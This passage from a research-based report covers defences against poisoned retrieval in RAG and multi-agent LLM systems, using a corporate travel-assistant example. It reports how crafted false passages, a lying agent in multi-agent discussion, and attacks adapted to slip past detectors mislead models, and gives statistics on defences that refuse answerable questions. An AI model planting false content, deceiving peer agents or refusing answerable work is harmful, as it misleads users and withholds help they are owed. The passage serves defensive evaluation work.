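These attack success rates combine two kinds of failure. In the debate, Korn counted the crafted attack as successful on 478 of the 921 questions, yet lists only 14 of the debate's answers as incorrect. Nearly all the rest must have been answers that presented the true and false claims together without choosing. Korn's counts for all 921 questions with the crafted passage give these percentages:

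| Design | Wrong answer | Several answers, no choice | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pipeline | 72.5 | 10.9 | 0.1 |
| Single searching agent | 29.3 | 18.2 | 1.0 |
| One-agent-per-document debate | 1.5 | 52.2 | 19.4 |
| Recursive reading | 29.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

On this count, the single searching agent and recursive reading gave almost the same number of wrong answers, 270 and 269. Most of the gap between them in attack success comes from undecided answers. The debate almost never ended with the false claim as its answer, but it seldom ended with the true one either. The employee at the airport is better off with an answer that names both the portal and ABC Travel Support than with one that names only ABC, but she still has to guess which to use.

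The debate was just as indecisive before Korn planted anything in the corpus, giving no definite answer to 41.4% of questions. Korn attributes this partly to the implementation. The original system used other models, and in its published description the agents read summaries of one another's replies, whereas Korn's agents read the replies themselves. We therefore can't infer much from these results about how well a good debate system would do.

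Recursive reading is hard to compare with the plain pipeline for a different reason. It worked from about 2,600 passages per question instead of ten, and a single false passage among 2,600 may have less influence however the model reads them. Korn could not give the plain pipeline the same material, since about 90% of these collections were too long for GPT-5-mini to read at once. The experiment therefore can't show whether the recursion or the extra evidence protected the answers. The searching agent could also read more than ten passages, so extra evidence may explain part of its advantage too.

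Korn's results do favour dividing by document in one respect. On questions where both kinds of false passage reached the model, the crafted wording raised attack success by 32 points for the plain pipeline and 30 for the searching agent, but made no measurable difference to the debate. The false claim still succeeded in the debate about half the time with either wording. Perhaps the persuasive wording was lost when each agent restated its document in its own words.

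### Debate compared with a vote

In Korn's debate, nine agents had genuine documents and one had a false document. A majority like that would win a simple vote without any discussion, so a debate is worth running only if it does better than a vote. Becker and colleagues compared debate with voting in the same experiments that tested the one-sentence warning.

Three copies of a model discussed a question for up to five rounds after none, one, two or all three of them had read a false passage. The baseline was a majority vote among three copies of the same model that answered separately, with the same number having read the passage. The two methods therefore differed only in whether the copies talked to one another.

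With one misinformed agent, debate was never clearly better than the vote, and on moral questions it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 percentage points. For example, suppose one of three agents has read the page about ABC Travel Support. The portal would win a vote by two to one, but in a debate the misinformed agent needs to persuade only one of the others for ABC to win.

When two or three agents were misinformed, debate often did better than the vote alone. With GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS, it scored up to 24 points higher when the agents voted at the end and up to 29 points higher when the last speaker's answer counted. With Llama 3.3, debate did better on moral questions, and on general knowledge when all three copies had read the passage, but slightly worse on common-sense questions.

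Three misinformed agents can help one another, probably because the models already had some relevant knowledge from training and the discussion gave them another chance to use it. Debate might therefore help less on questions about the travel company's contracts. When all three agents had read the false passage, debate still ended 16 to 45 points below a single copy that had not read it.

Misinformed agents had more chances to change their peers' answers because they disagreed with them far more often, in 50 to 93% of pairs compared with 7 to 39% for the other agents. In a disagreement, though, agents adopted a misinformed peer's answer no more often than any other peer's.

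Speaking order mattered too. When the misinformed agent spoke last, other agents adopted its answer in 24 to 62% of cases, compared with at most 17% when it spoke first. A company that uses debate should therefore not let the last speaker decide alone, at least when it expects most retrieved pages to be sound.

True information also spread between agents. On common-sense questions, giving one agent a true passage produced 48 to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage did only 25 to 28% of the damage of giving it to all three. The difference was smaller on general-knowledge questions, and one model showed none. This is a reason to give at least one agent access to the supplier list, though a program could also give all of them the relevant entry.

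Becker and colleagues also added a verifier, an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. With one misinformed agent in the group, the verifier changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy. On moral questions it lowered accuracy by 7 points for one model and 8 for another.

Becker and colleagues think the verifier was run too late, after the agents had stated their answers. It was also only one more model call, so it could not look anything up. The one-sentence warning had more effect than the verifier. The debate itself used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, while the three separate answers used 900 to 4,800.

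The size of these effects depends on the passages. For the debates, Becker and colleagues chose false passages that two other models had confirmed as misleading. On the common-sense and moral questions, these did three to seven times as much damage as the rest. The agents in each debate were all copies of one model, so the experiment does not show whether a mixed group would do better.

### When each agent has part of the facts

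A vote works only if several agents can each answer the question independently. Sometimes they can't, as with the two travel pages that had to be read together to show that training courses go through the portal. If a different agent reads each page, the agents have to share what they found.

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, studied this situation with 120 short stories in which characters move an object from place to place. Each of five agents saw only some of the moves, but together they had enough information to work out where the object ended up. The agents gave testimony, discussed it for three rounds and voted privately. In a second version of each story, one agent that had seen the last move lied about it. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5 each played all the stories.

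Before the agents exchanged any information, more than three-quarters of their votes were "unknown". When all the agents testified honestly, at least three of the four other agents found the right place in 72.5% of runs, so dividing the facts among agents can work. When one agent lied, the figure fell to 14.2%. In about half of the failures, most of the agents chose the false location, and in the rest they reached no agreement.

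The true answer was available in every run, because an honest agent had also seen the last move and reported it. The other three agents mentioned the two testimonies about equally often, but 70.7% of their statements endorsed the false one and 25.4% the true one. Even among agents whose statements drew on both testimonies, fewer than 45% voted for the right place. As with the contradiction prompt, the models often chose wrongly even though they had the conflicting evidence.

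Unlike a false web page, a lying agent can argue back. Yan and colleagues also ran a version closer to a false page, using only GPT-5.5, in which the witness testified once and then left. When the witness said nothing useful, the other four agents found the truth in 93 of 120 runs. When it made a false statement, they found the truth in about 37. A single false statement therefore caused most of the harm, and honest agents kept repeating it.

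Adding agents with no evidence of their own made the group more cautious but no more accurate. Adding three observers to the discussion reduced the number of majorities for the false location by 90%, but majorities for the true location also fell. This resembles Korn's debate, where the agents avoided wrong answers mostly by declining to answer. All three models ran with reasoning set to low or switched off, so these figures may understate what the models can do.

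If agents also keep memories and publish what they believe, a false claim can survive much longer after its source stops spreading it. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents could exchange messages, save private notes, search a simulated web and add articles to it. Some agents promoted invented claims, and up to 96% of the honest agents came to accept them. When the promoters stopped, acceptance barely declined, because their articles and the honest agents' notes remained. Corrections aimed at the specific claim worked better than general precautions, and at best reduced acceptance from 84.4% to 27.8%.

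In that experiment, honest agents that accepted a claim normally published an article supporting it, which real assistants may not do. But acceptance stayed high even when the honest agents never published. A company that deletes the page about ABC Travel Support would therefore also have to find every note and summary that an agent had made from it.

### What handoffs lose

Dividing the work among agents always creates handoffs, the texts that one agent passes to the next. The next agent usually works from the handoff alone, so it can't consider anything the handoff leaves out.

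Suppose the agent that reads the tenth page reports, "One page, edited by a contractor, names ABC Travel Support. I found no sign of a contract." A second agent shortens this and the reports on the other pages to "Company pages name the Corporate Travel Portal and ABC Travel Support." A third writes an answer offering the employee both contacts. None of the three has invented anything, but the employee doesn't learn that only one page named ABC, that a contractor edited that page, or that the first agent found no sign of a contract.

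*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) reports that summaries and memory notes can drop the mark that a claim was unverified. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) describes a similar loss, comparing full transcripts of Japanese health videos with shortened versions. Shortening mainly removed conversational hedges, the informal phrases speakers use to show they are unsure. Formal expressions of uncertainty became slightly more common, but not enough to compensate. The loss varied with the method of shortening, so a company can test several methods and keep the one that preserves the most hedges.

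A handoff can also mention a warning but weaken it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who flags a missing approval. The handoff mentions the approval but calls it a formality, so the next agent sends the message the reviewer meant to stop. A check that only searched the handoff for the word "approval" would miss this.

Some of the uncertainty is lost because of the output format. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may be weighing several possibilities when the software requires it to fill in one field or choose one action. If a form has a single box for "emergency provider", an agent that is 60% sure the answer is "Corporate Travel Portal" enters the same text as it would if it were certain. The next agent then treats the entry as settled.

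Each additional agent adds another chance of losing the mark "unverified". If each handoff keeps the mark 90% of the time (an illustrative figure) and the losses are independent, the mark survives four handoffs about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A long chain of specialists can therefore do worse than a short one, even if each agent is fairly careful.

*Facts Without Rules* (2026) studied a related kind of mark, which shows who may see a private fact. When an earlier agent had dropped the mark, a later agent that disclosed the fact was acting correctly on the information it had, so checking only the last agent would miss the cause. After three handoffs, disclosures sometimes became rarer even though more marks had been lost, because the fact itself had also been lost. Counting wrong final answers can likewise hide losses between agents.

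A company can test handoffs by comparing each one with the text it came from. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) contains a checklist for summaries that would suit this purpose. Its questions include whether a summary leaves out words such as "may" or "suggests", whether it presents a preliminary finding as an established fact, and whether it still attributes each claim to the right source. A language model normally has to answer these questions and can make mistakes, but it needs no evidence beyond the two texts.

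### A record that stays with the claim

A program can keep caveats in a record attached to the claim, so that they don't depend on each agent repeating them. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a framework that stores the claim separately from its source, its evidence, its support status and the history of which agents passed it on. In its experiments, unsupported claims changed as they went through an ordinary chain of agents. With the framework, agents better preserved the claims' meaning and origin, whether they all ran on one model or on several.

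For the travel question, the records might look like this:

| Field | Portal | ABC Travel Support |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The Corporate Travel Portal handles cancelled flights | ABC Travel Support handles cancelled flights |
| Source | Pages 1 to 9, all copied from page 1 | Page 10, last edited by a contractor |
| Passed on by | Page reader, summariser | Page reader, summariser |
| Check made | Look-up in the supplier list, today at 09:14 | Look-up in the supplier list, today at 09:14 |
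| Result | Current contract found | No contract found |
| Permitted use | May appear as a contact | May appear only in a report of conflicting pages |

The check and its result need separate fields because "verified" alone would not show whether the program had consulted the supplier list or only compared the claim with page 10. The source field keeps nine copies of one page from looking like nine confirmations.

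The program itself should fill in the source, the check and the result in each record, and copy them unchanged from one agent to the next. If a language model rewrites the record at every step, the record can lose its caveats as easily as a summary can. *Facts Without Rules* recommends fixed fields for this reason. It also advises a system to stop when it can't fill in a field with confidence, instead of passing on a guess.

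Agents also combine claims, which makes the record harder to maintain. If one agent concludes from two pages that training courses go through the portal, the new claim needs links to both pages. Its status should be no better than that of the weaker page. EA-Graph applies this rule to its chains of support.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* that current multi-agent systems generally lack a trail from a claim back to its evidence. Without one, a company can't tell whether five agents that agree have five separate sources or have all read the same message passed on by another agent.

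The framework in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* does not verify or block claims, so a model may read "no contract found" in the record and still recommend ABC Travel Support. For something as specific as a contact, the company can let ordinary software decide. Before the answer goes out, a program checks each provider it names against the records and removes any whose permitted use does not include appearing as a contact.

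## Testing the layer and deciding when to refuse an answer

Suppose that in a trial, the travel company's verification layer stops nearly every answer that recommends ABC Travel Support. That alone doesn't show the layer works well, because a program that refused every question would stop all of them. Yu and colleagues count a refusal as a failed attack, so that program would get a perfect score by their measure.

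### What to measure

The company needs to measure at least six things: accuracy when all the documents are sound, attack success, refusals, false alarms (genuine pages that the layer blocks), cost and delay. *GuardRAG* (2026), a filter that works after retrieval, is a reasonable example to follow for the document checks. It reports attack success, accuracy, and the shares of planted and genuine documents that the filter removes.

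Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, recommend collecting four answers to every question, using clean and poisoned documents, each with and without the defence. This shows which answers the defence spoils as well as which it repairs. They tested a version of TrustRAG on 100 two-document questions, each with one planted passage. With the defence, the planted answer disappeared from 20 responses but appeared in 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. Counting only the repairs would have made it look as if TrustRAG had stopped a third of the successful attacks.

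Refusal rates also need to be compared with and without planted documents. In tests by Yu and colleagues, TrustRAG refused 27% of questions when the documents were clean and 12% when they included planted ones, so it mostly refused questions it could safely have answered.

Cordon-MAS took 2.2 times as long as the undefended system and cost 2.8 times as much. Korn estimates that the plain pipeline cost $0.0004 per question and recursive reading cost $0.063, more than a hundred times as much. The debate took a median of 337 seconds, mostly because its agents ran one after another. An employee at an airport won't wait that long, so the company could set a deadline and count late answers as refusals.

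If the assistant runs its own searches, the company should also log which pages it found and which it opened. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, examined 12,000 runs of such agents and found that many wrong answers came from agents that had seen search snippets but never opened a document. When a program rejected any answer given before the agent had opened one, accuracy on those questions rose by 15 to 20 percentage points. A better check of page contents could not have helped in those cases, because the agent had not read the pages.

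### Choosing the denominator

The same experiment can produce quite different attack success rates, depending on which questions the evaluator counts. These are Korn's results for the plain pipeline with ordinary false passages:

| Questions counted | Attack success |
|---|---|
| All 921 | 32.8% |
| Those where the retriever returned the false passage | 52.1% |
| Those the system answered correctly without it | 30.7% |
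| Those that meet both conditions | 49.3% |

The first figure estimates how often users would get the planted answer if someone had written one such passage for every question. But the retriever missed the passage for over a third of the questions, so those questions did not test whether the model would resist it. The last figure measures how often the passage misled a system that had received it and would otherwise have been right, so it is the better measure of the model or of a check after retrieval. The two figures are nearly equal for the crafted passage, which the retriever nearly always returned. Attack success was 83.0% over all questions and 81.9% over the restricted set.

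The restricted figure also has a drawback, since each design is tested on a different set of questions. The debate's restricted figure leaves out nearly half the test questions because the debate so often gave no definite answer even when nothing was planted. An evaluator should publish both figures and the number of questions behind each.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether the evaluator measures it per page, per question or as a share of blocked pages. If a filter wrongly blocks 5% of genuine pages and its errors are independent, about 40% of questions that retrieve ten genuine pages lose at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If one page in 1,000 is false and the same filter catches 80% of false pages, it blocks 8 false pages and about 500 genuine ones in every 10,000.

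*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences and found that 12 gave no false-alarm rate at the threshold the defence used. A good AUC doesn't make up for this omission, because it measures only how well a detector ranks pages, not how many it misclassifies at its threshold. When Kumar and Sahaym padded the planted passages in a medical test to a normal length, their detector kept an AUC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of the passages at its set threshold. With the threshold moved to allow 5% false alarms, it missed 32.1%.

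A threshold can also fail when the number of planted passages changes. Dahal and Xiong set two detectors to raise false alarms on 1% of clean questions. When one of five passages was planted, each detector stopped 59 of the 60 answers that contained the planted claim. When all five were planted, neither detector stopped any of the 96 such answers. The detectors looked for passages whose retrieval scores stood out from the rest, and no passage stands out when all of them are planted.

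### Errors in automatic grading

Researchers usually have a program grade the answers because there can be thousands of them. The simplest method searches each answer for the planted claim, but it counts "ABC Travel Support is not an approved provider" as a successful attack even though that answer rejects the claim. Dahal and Xiong read the 40 answers that TrustRAG had changed in their test. Of the 20 apparent new failures, 6 endorsed the planted claim and 14 mentioned it while questioning or rejecting the evidence. Of the 20 apparent repairs, 16 were real. TrustRAG had therefore helped, although the text search showed no net change.

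The choice of scoring method can reverse a ranking. On Natural Questions, a text search found the planted answer in 46 of TrustRAG's answers and 42 of those from a keyword method based on RobustRAG. When GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers endorsed the planted claim, the counts were 7 for TrustRAG and 20 for the keyword method. *GuardRAG* still uses text search to measure both attack success and accuracy, so an answer that named both the portal and ABC Travel Support would count as both correct and a successful attack.

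One defence did harm, according to both methods. Telling Llama 3 8B to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the rate at which it endorsed the planted answer on the two-document questions from 35% to 61%, according to the judge. This is a good reason to test even a one-sentence warning before using it.

LLM judges also make mistakes. Korn's judge sorted answers into seven categories and agreed with human labels on 86.5% of 384 answers. One category was for answers that were correct and flagged the contradiction. The judge found all 16 of these but wrongly added 17 more, so it was right only about 48.5% of the time when it chose that category. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

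Most of the wrongly added answers were correct but did not flag a contradiction, so the mistake barely changes the accuracy figures but roughly doubles the rate at which systems seem to detect false documents. When Korn had planted no false documents, the judge still marked 17% of the debate's answers as flagging a contradiction.

A company should check a sample of each type of verdict by hand, because a high overall agreement rate can hide poor agreement on one type. It should also report how often the judge gives no definite verdict. Dahal and Xiong's judge agreed with people on 64 of 69 definite verdicts about endorsement. But when they asked it whether TrustRAG's answers to 200 clean two-document questions were correct, it gave no definite verdict on 147, so they couldn't tell whether the defence had kept the answers useful.

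Having a second model check the grades takes less work than reading the answers by hand. Roh and Han had Gemini 2.5 Pro regrade 450 answers that GPT-5-mini had graded, and the two models' grades agreed closely. But models often make the same mistakes, so a second judge can't fully replace reading some of the answers.

### Variation between runs

Yu and colleagues report that the attack success rate against Cordon-MAS on scientific claims ranged from 2.0% to 26.5% across random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. This range understates the variation because the 26.5% figure came from the improved Auditor. With the original Auditor, the rate on that sample was 46.9%.

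Yu and colleagues think the gap arose because the second sample had more planted documents that supported one another. Random selection of questions would very rarely produce such a large gap, so something else in the set-up may also have differed. A company that had run only the first test would have expected about one failure in 50 but might have got nearly one in two.

A useful rule is that a measured share p from n questions has a margin of error of about

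2 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a share near one half, the margin of error is 14 percentage points with 50 questions, 10 with 100 and 3 with 921. If no attack succeeds in n attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 questions without a successful attack. These figures assume that the questions are independent. Dahal and Xiong calculated their margins by group because their questions shared planted passages in groups of ten.

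The models' randomness adds to this. A pilot for *TriShieldRAG* with ten questions measured attack success rates of 50%, 50% and 60%, and a repeat with identical inputs measured 40%, 40% and 70%. With 100 questions, the rates varied by at most 2.3 points between trials. The company should run each test several times and use the same questions for both versions of its system.

### The price of a refusal

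A layer that refuses doubtful questions loses some right answers to avoid wrong ones. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points.

With clean documents, Yu and colleagues estimate that Cordon-MAS gave about 49% right answers and 11% wrong ones, and refused 40% of questions. The plain system gave about 53% right and 47% wrong. Cordon-MAS therefore scores higher when

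0.49 − 0.11c > 0.53 − 0.47c

which means when c is above 0.04/0.36, or about 0.11. A wrong answer has to do only about a ninth as much harm as a right one does good. The refusals were also far from random, since refusing a random 40% of the plain system's questions would have left 32% right and 28% wrong.

The estimate is rough, because Yu and colleagues graded correctness on only three of their five question sets and counted partly correct answers as wrong. On those three sets the plain system averaged 60% right, not 53%. Calculating each set separately from their figures gives very different thresholds:

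| Questions | Cordon-MAS: right, wrong, refused | Plain system: right, wrong | Cordon-MAS wins if c is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific claims | 64%, 10%, 26% | 46%, 54% | 0 |
| Web search | 64%, 15%, 21% | 67%, 33% | 0.17 |
| Natural Questions | 39%, 11%, 50% | 66%, 34% | 1.17 |

Cordon-MAS is the better choice on scientific claims even if wrong answers carry no penalty, because it also gives more right answers. On Natural Questions, it is better only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. A company should therefore do this calculation with its own questions.

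The overall figures also show when neither system should answer. Refusing everything scores 0, which beats the plain system once c exceeds 1.13 and Cordon-MAS once it exceeds about 4.5. More generally, if p is the probability that an answer is right, the assistant should give it only when p − (1 − p)c is above 0, or

p > c/(1 + c)

For c = 4 that means a probability above 80%, and for c = 100 above 99%. A correct airline number saves a traveller some time, while a false one led to a $4,500 charge on Marcia Hannon's card. For phone numbers, c is probably so high that the assistant should take them only from the supplier list.

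A similar rule applies to blocking single pages. If letting a false page through is ρ times as harmful as blocking a genuine one, a filter should block every page whose probability of being false is at least 1/(1 + ρ), or about 5% for ρ = 20. Kumar and Sahaym point out that this rule works only if the filter's probabilities are accurate for the documents it is used on. In 12 of the 26 conditions they tested, the rule changed no decisions because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1.

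### When refusing does harm

A refusal can do harm. The employee at the airport, if refused an answer, may search the web for a phone number and find a fraudulent one. If each refusal loses h points, Cordon-MAS beats the plain system overall only when c is above about 0.11 + 1.11h. With h at 0.5, a wrong answer must lose more than about two-thirds of the points a right one earns.

Cordon-MAS refused two-document questions most often, so people with more complicated questions would get the least help. Some attackers also want to cause refusals. Kumar and Sahaym include such attacks in their tests, along with attacks meant to get genuine documents blocked. An attacker could disable the travel assistant by planting pages that contradict the portal's number, because a cautious layer would then stop giving that number out. An evaluator who counts every refusal as a successful defence would miss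 this attack.

The company can make refusals less harmful by having the assistant withhold only the doubtful part of an answer. The assistant could say that its pages conflict on who handles cancelled flights, and still give the contact in the supplier list. If the list is unavailable, the assistant could direct the employee to a staffed desk whose number the company has stored outside the corpus.

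### Attackers who adapt

Most tests use planted texts that someone wrote before the defence existed. A real attacker can study the defence and change the texts. *TriShieldRAG* shows how much this can matter:

| Questions and attack | No defence | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, published attack | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions, adapted attack | 56% | 62% |
| Two-document questions, published attack | 89% | 10% |
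| Two-document questions, adapted attack | 86% | 85% |

The attacker changed only the presentation of the documents, not their false claims, and did not use access to the retriever. The first layer had relied on a telltale feature of the published texts, and without that feature it blocked none of 500 documents. The second layer, which favored documents that agreed with one another, tended to rank the planted ones above the genuine ones. When the three models in the last layer disagreed, the system dropped the least trusted document, which was often the genuine one. In a test where all five documents were planted, the models agreed most strongly and the attack succeeded 99% of the time.

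Adapting the attack also made it less successful against the undefended Natural Questions system, from 79% to 56%. An evaluator should therefore compare a defence with an undefended system under the same attack, because comparing 62% with the original 79% would make a useless defence look helpful.

Kumar and Sahaym found that published tests often use planted texts with features that give them away. Of the 21 evaluations they reviewed, at least 8 used texts with one such feature, and 5 others used texts that differed from genuine ones in length or repetition. When they removed the first feature from an existing set of planted texts, the share that a published filter missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%, and the retriever still returned 93% of the texts. An attacker who could see which documents got through and revise them accordingly got 97.7% past the researchers' own detector.

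Adaptive testing is no longer rare. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, found little cause for concern about adaptive testing in 51% of the studies on poisoning and injection. It also notes that adaptive attackers routinely defeat defences that had appeared to work. To test its own layer, the company can give someone full knowledge of it and a fixed amount of time to revise the false documents. The company should also record whether the revised documents still reach the model, as *GuardRAG* does, because an attack that fails in retrieval doesn't test the later checks.

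### A minimum test set

Planted documents are only part of what the layer will meet. The company's test set needs at least these six kinds of case:

| Case | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | One page has a typing mistake in the portal's number | The right number |
| Stale page | A page names a provider whose contract has ended | The current provider |
| Copies | Five pages repeat one page's wrong contact, and two separately written pages have the right one | The right contact |
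| Several agreeing false sources | All ten pages name ABC Travel Support in different words | The provider in the supplier list, or a refusal |
| True but misleading statement | A note correctly says that nobody has revised the portal's page since last year | Still the portal |
| Legitimate correction | One new notice changes the portal's number, and nine older pages have the old one | The new number |

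The last case needs to be paired with a false notice that has the same wording but a wrong number. A layer that accepts both notices is too permissive, and one that rejects both will keep giving out the old number. The layer can tell them apart only by using an outside record, such as one of who issued each notice.

Every case also needs a version with sound documents, so that the company can collect all four answers that Dahal and Xiong recommend. The cases should use facts that the models can't have learned in training. Korn acknowledges that GPT-5-mini probably already knew many answers to Natural Questions, and such prior knowledge would make a system look better at weighing documents than it is.

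Before using the set, the company should check that the false pages don't differ from the genuine ones in some trivial way. On one medical set, Kumar and Sahaym found that a detector that only counted words caught every planted passage with no false alarms. If counting words works that well on the travel pages, the company has to rewrite the test.

The company should report results separately for each kind of case, because an average depends on how many of each kind it included. With 100 questions of each kind, the margin of error for each result is at most about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a layer that fails on half the legitimate corrections, but not to choose between two layers that differ by 5 points.
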